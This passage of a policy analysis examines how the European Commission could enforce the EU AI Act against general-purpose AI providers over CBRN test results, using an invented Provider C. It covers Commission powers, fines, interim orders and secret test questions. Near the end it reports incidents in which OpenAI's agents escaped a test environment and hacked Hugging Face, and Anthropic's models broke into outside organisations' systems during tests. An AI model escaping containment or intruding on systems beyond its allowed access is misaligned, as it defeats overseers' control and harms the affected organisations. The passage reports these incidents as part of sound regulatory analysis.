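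| Report uplift in a standard format | Results, scoring and human baselines | The same measures, presented in the same way |

Opus 5.5 illustrates the first priority. If its biological safeguards impede an organisation's research, the organisation can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The Code already requires a description of how safeguards differ between versions, so the AI Office could ask for more detail about those differences without waiting for a revised Code.

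Each threshold might have a specific response attached to it. For example, if a model raises the chance at stage 2 above 0.3, the provider would block a listed set of requests, and above 0.4 it would offer those abilities only to vetted institutions. The AI Office could check whether the provider had taken these steps much more easily than it could check a promise to apply "enhanced safeguards".

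A standard format for reporting uplift would take little effort and would prevent errors such as mistaking the odds ratio in the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio for a ratio of accuracies. It could require both groups' success rates, the number of participants, the time allowed and a confidence interval. Readers could then calculate whichever ratio they wanted.

GovAI is a subcontractor in the Lot 1 consortium, which is supposed to give the AI Office a template for reporting risk assessments. Both its public recommendations and its paid work may therefore shape what providers have to report. Stricter requirements could also create more work for evaluators, including GovAI's partners. The recommendations may still be right, but the AI Office should get comments from providers and from evaluators outside the consortium before adopting them. Some of the recommendations would also need new guidance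 or a revised Code.

### The case for leaving providers some discretion

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers providers support for discretion. Its opening principles call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and recognise that the best ways to assess and secure these models are still changing. A provider that can show equal or better safety by a more efficient method should get credit for it. The principles also favour safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine, which a uniform filtering rule might not allow.

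The history of CBRN tests supports this argument. If the Code had required one particular multiple-choice benchmark in 2025, providers might now be spending money on a test that leading models get nearly perfect scores on. Providers also know their own models best and can often adapt a test to a new ability faster than a regulator can revise its guidance.

These are good reasons to let providers choose and improve their tests, but much weaker reasons to let each provider report results in its own way. A provider can invent a new test and still state its sample size, baseline and margin of error in a common format.

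Providers' discretion over how much risk is acceptable is the hardest to defend. The provider earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people a biological attack could harm have no say in the decision. Providers can fairly answer that neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. If two companies estimated the same number of expected deaths and only one released its model, the AI Office would have no common limit for judging which was right.

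## How the Commission uses the results to enforce the law

The Commission can fine a provider over a worrying CBRN test result only if it connects the result to a breach of one of the provider's duties, because a high score does not itself break the AI Act. A provider breaks the Act by failing to evaluate its model properly, failing to assess and reduce the risk, or obstructing the Commission.

Suppose the Lot 1 consortium tests a model from an invented company, Provider C, through the API that any customer can use. The model solves far more of the private virology problems than the AI Office expected from the results in Provider C's Model Report. The table lists the Commission's powers in order.

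| Power | Who decides | What it takes | Where Lot 1's work can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | AI Office | No particular evidence | Briefings, and tests of models on sale |
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a risk at EU level | Findings that the AI Office shares with the panel |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | A stated legal basis and purpose | Questions about gaps in the provider's tests |
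| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the board of member states | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Tests, risk models and reporting templates |
| Measures (Article 93) | Commission | Necessity; for mitigation, also serious concern from an Article 92 evaluation | Advice on whether a safeguard would work |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent infringement | Supporting evidence |

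The Commission doesn't have to use every power in turn. For instance, it can request information without first receiving an alert. References to the AI Office in the EU AI Act mean the Commission.

### From a warning to an evaluation

The consortium's result would reach the AI Office as part of its ordinary monitoring. The Office can also receive warnings from people who know the model or the company. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build products on GPAI models. An employee who knew that Provider C had cut a virology test short could report it through the whistleblower tool.

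The scientific panel can raise the matter on its own initiative by issuing a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving all the information it asked for to decide whether to act or close the alert. If the panel needs evidence from a provider for one of its tasks, a third of the members can authorise a request to the AI Office, which decides whether to pass it on.

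The Commission would probably ask Provider C for information next. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The consortium could help write the questions, for example by suggesting that the Commission ask which version of the model the provider tested, how many attempts it allowed per question, and whether any outside evaluator had access to a version without safeguards.

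If the answers leave doubts, the AI Office can invite Provider C to a structured dialogue about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. The office can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under its service contract, the consortium can advise the AI Office that a model looks dangerous, and the Office can use that advice to decide what to investigate. But the Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern. The consortium's own test of the public API would not meet that condition, however good it was, so the AI Office would have to open a formal evaluation and reproduce the result, perhaps using the consortium's questions.

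The Commission could appoint members of the consortium as experts to run that evaluation, and it could argue that the 2025 tender counts as a procurement procedure for appointing them. Provider C could object to their appointment, but the Implementing Regulation gives it no equivalent right to object to the consortium as an adviser.

### Mitigation, restriction and recall

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It may also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk after an Article 92 evaluation, and it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

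Oddly, the provision on compliance omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate, so the Commission can't use that provision to order a missing CBRN assessment. Another oddity is that the wording expressly requires an evaluation for mitigation but not for a recall, which is the more severe measure. The Commission would still be unwise to recall a model without an evaluation, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a court would ask why a filter or an access limit wasn't enough.

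Under Article 93, a provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. Provider C might agree to refuse a list of virology requests, have an outside team attack the filter, and send the results to the AI Office every month. This would be quicker than a dispute if the commitments are specific enough to check.

Providers also have a right to be heard. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which gives companies at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

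### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. If Provider C had a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

which is well above €15 million and is therefore the limit. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, reads the 3% as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a laboratory that belongs to a large technology company would face a much higher limit than its own revenue suggests.

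The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four kinds of infringement. The table applies them to Provider C.

| What Provider C did | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Released the model without an adequate CBRN evaluation | Yes, as a breach of Article 55 |
| Answered a request by reporting 20 days of outside testing, when the evaluator had 5 | Yes, as incorrect information |
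| Refused to add a safeguard that the Commission had requested under Article 93 | Yes |
| Gave the Commission's evaluators only the filtered version, when the decision required the unfiltered one | Yes, as a failure to give access |
| Skipped an outside test that the Code of Practice requires, but met Article 55 in another way | No, because the Code is voluntary |
| Built a model that scores higher than every virologist | No, if it assessed and reduced the risk |

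A false statement in a Model Report is harder to classify. The provision on incorrect information directly follows the one on Article 91 requests, so Provider C could argue that it doesn't cover a document sent under a voluntary code. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same information and fining Provider C if it repeated the false statement.

The €600 million is the maximum fine. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made. Even the maximum would equal only about 11 days of Provider C's turnover. A restriction on its best model in the EU might cost a large company more than the fine.

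### Keeping a model off the market

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure for fines. The Commission can investigate and request measures before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market.

The Commission can issue an interim order only if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first examination points to a breach. Suppose Provider C plans to release a successor in ten days. A test result showing that the successor could help novices make a virus would support the claim of urgency, but it wouldn't establish an infringement. If Provider C had tested the successor only with its filters on, the Commission would also have evidence that the evaluation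 was inadequate, and could argue that both conditions were met.

The Model Report may arrive only on release day, so the Commission may not learn of the gap until customers are already using the model. An interim order is then more likely to interrupt a release than to prevent one.

The Regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures. A company could lose months of sales over a preliminary finding, so it would have good reason to challenge a weak order in court.

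### The provider's defence

Before the Commission can fine Provider C, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The draft Regulation had allowed only 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The observations may be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

The minimum period of three weeks is shorter than the Code's 20 business days for most evaluations, so Provider C could not repeat a full evaluation in that time. It can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission should normally grant one when the case depends on a test the provider has never seen.

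Once Provider C has received the findings, it can also see the documents they mention from the Commission's file, with confidential passages removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share what they read with the company. The Commission can require them to read some or all of it at the Commission's premises.

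Under these rules, an evaluator that voluntarily gives the Commission a report agrees that the provider's side may get access to it. If the evaluator doesn't identify its business secrets when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the report as containing none. SecureBio, for example, would want to mark its unpublished questions and any results from other companies' models as business secrets before handing them over.

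The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. Each formal step, such as a request for information or for access to a model, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If Provider C's infringement ended on 1 March 2027, a request on 1 March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035. Later steps could extend it to March 2037 at most, not counting any time a court spent reviewing the decision. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if the provider broke its commitments or the systemic risk changed significantly.

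### Uncertain results as evidence

Suppose the Commission's experts run a trial in which 45 of 100 people complete a safe stand-in for stage 2 of the invented attack. Provider C has set its limit at 40% and has promised to act at 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 35% to 55%.

The whole interval lies above 30%, so the result is strong evidence that Provider C should have acted. It is weaker evidence that the model exceeds the 40% limit. If the true rate were exactly 40%, a trial of this size would produce 45 or more successes about 18% of the time. The Commission could reasonably call this a serious and substantiated concern and request mitigation, but a fine for exceeding the limit would be much easier to challenge.

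EU law often lets authorities protect health before the science is certain, which supports restricting a model on incomplete evidence. That argument does little to justify a fine, because a fine punishes past conduct. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, and in competition cases it has required the Commission's evidence to be accurate, reliable and consistent. Provider C's lawyers would ask whether the participants resembled the attackers in the risk scenario, whether a harmless task was a fair substitute for a dangerous one, and whether the experts had tested the version on sale.

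The Commission would do better to base a fine on how the provider tested its model than on the model's exact score. A contract for five days of testing, or a log showing that nobody tried the model with web search, is easier to prove than a probability. The Commission would then need the test result only to show that the omission mattered.

The Commission will also need careful records. If it has made the provider turn off logging, its own record may be the only one. It would have to keep every question and answer, the settings, and an identifier for the exact version of the model. Otherwise, the provider could argue that nobody can check the result.

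### Secret questions and the right of defence

Private tests sharpen this conflict. Provider C can't check the answer keys for mistakes without seeing the questions, but showing it the questions would defeat the purpose of keeping them private.

The rule on outside experts is a workable compromise. A virologist working for Provider C could read the questions at the Commission's premises and challenge the answers without showing them to the company. But the virologist couldn't ask the company's engineers about a particular answer, and the few people qualified for the job may already work for the Commission or the consortium.

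In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from outside experts if disclosure would harm whoever submitted it more than it would help the defence. The exception does not list danger to the public as a ground, though that is the main reason to keep CBRN questions secret. The Commission might instead call its private test an internal document, which the right of access does not cover. A court would probably be reluctant to uphold a fine that depended on a test nobody on the defence side had seen.

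The Commission could keep some questions secret by splitting the test. With 300 private questions, it could use 150 as evidence, accept that the provider's experts will see them, and keep the other 150 for future models. Each half would give a less precise result than the full test. For a model that scores 50%, the margin of error would grow from about 6 percentage points with 300 questions to about 8 with 150.

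### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has not publicly reported a CBRN evaluation under Article 92, an order to mitigate CBRN risk, or a fine against a GPAI provider. All the known cases concern other subjects. A CBRN evaluation could be under way without the public knowing, since the AI Act protects confidential information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th, so the 29th was probably when the Commission made them public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered the access companies give to external evaluators and how companies handle outside safety recommendations.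 These questions are the closest to CBRN testing, and the Commission hasn't published any of the answers.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Mondaq and Euractiv report that this number counts the companies asked about copyright and training data, so the number asked about safety may be much smaller. Virkkunen said that some providers got no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

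It is also unclear how binding the first letters were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

Two incidents from the summer then drew most of the attention. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The scientific panel held a special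 meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission received the replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

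### Does the law cover testing?

The cases could settle whether the Commission's powers cover internal testing, which matters for CBRN risk because a provider may discover a dangerous ability long before release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that they don't, because the Act exempts research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, see the same gap and want it closed.

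The Commission rejects this. Regnier argues that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, and he included biological and chemical misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Bloomberg's sources argued more narrowly that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. That argument seems easier to defend when the company already sells the model or a closely related one in the EU, because its duty to assess that model's risks has clearly begun. It would be harder to apply to a completely new model that only the company's researchers had used. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately commented to Bloomberg.

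### Staff and foreign providers

A CBRN case would need lawyers, engineers and biologists for months. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If they divided their time equally among the four compulsory risks, the equivalent of ten full-time staff would cover CBRN for every provider and every new model. By October the Office had about 125 staff in all, according to The New Indian Express. The consortium can supply specialists, but it can't make decisions or defend them in court.

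Benifei wants more technical staff and political backing for the Office. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and is building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. These should help, but the test environments are useful only if providers make their models available in them.

Most of the leading providers are American. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But enforcement may also depend on the US government, whose export restrictions have already delayed European tests of Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official told AFP that such a delay could happen again, and that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against US firms because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology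 laws to target American companies.

The Commission's power to reduce CBRN risk is also limited by its jurisdiction, however strong the political will. It can order Provider C to withdraw its model from the EU, but people elsewhere could go on using it, and an epidemic that began outside Europe could still spread to Europe. A safeguard that the provider applies to the model worldwide would protect Europeans better than withdrawal from the EU alone, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure.
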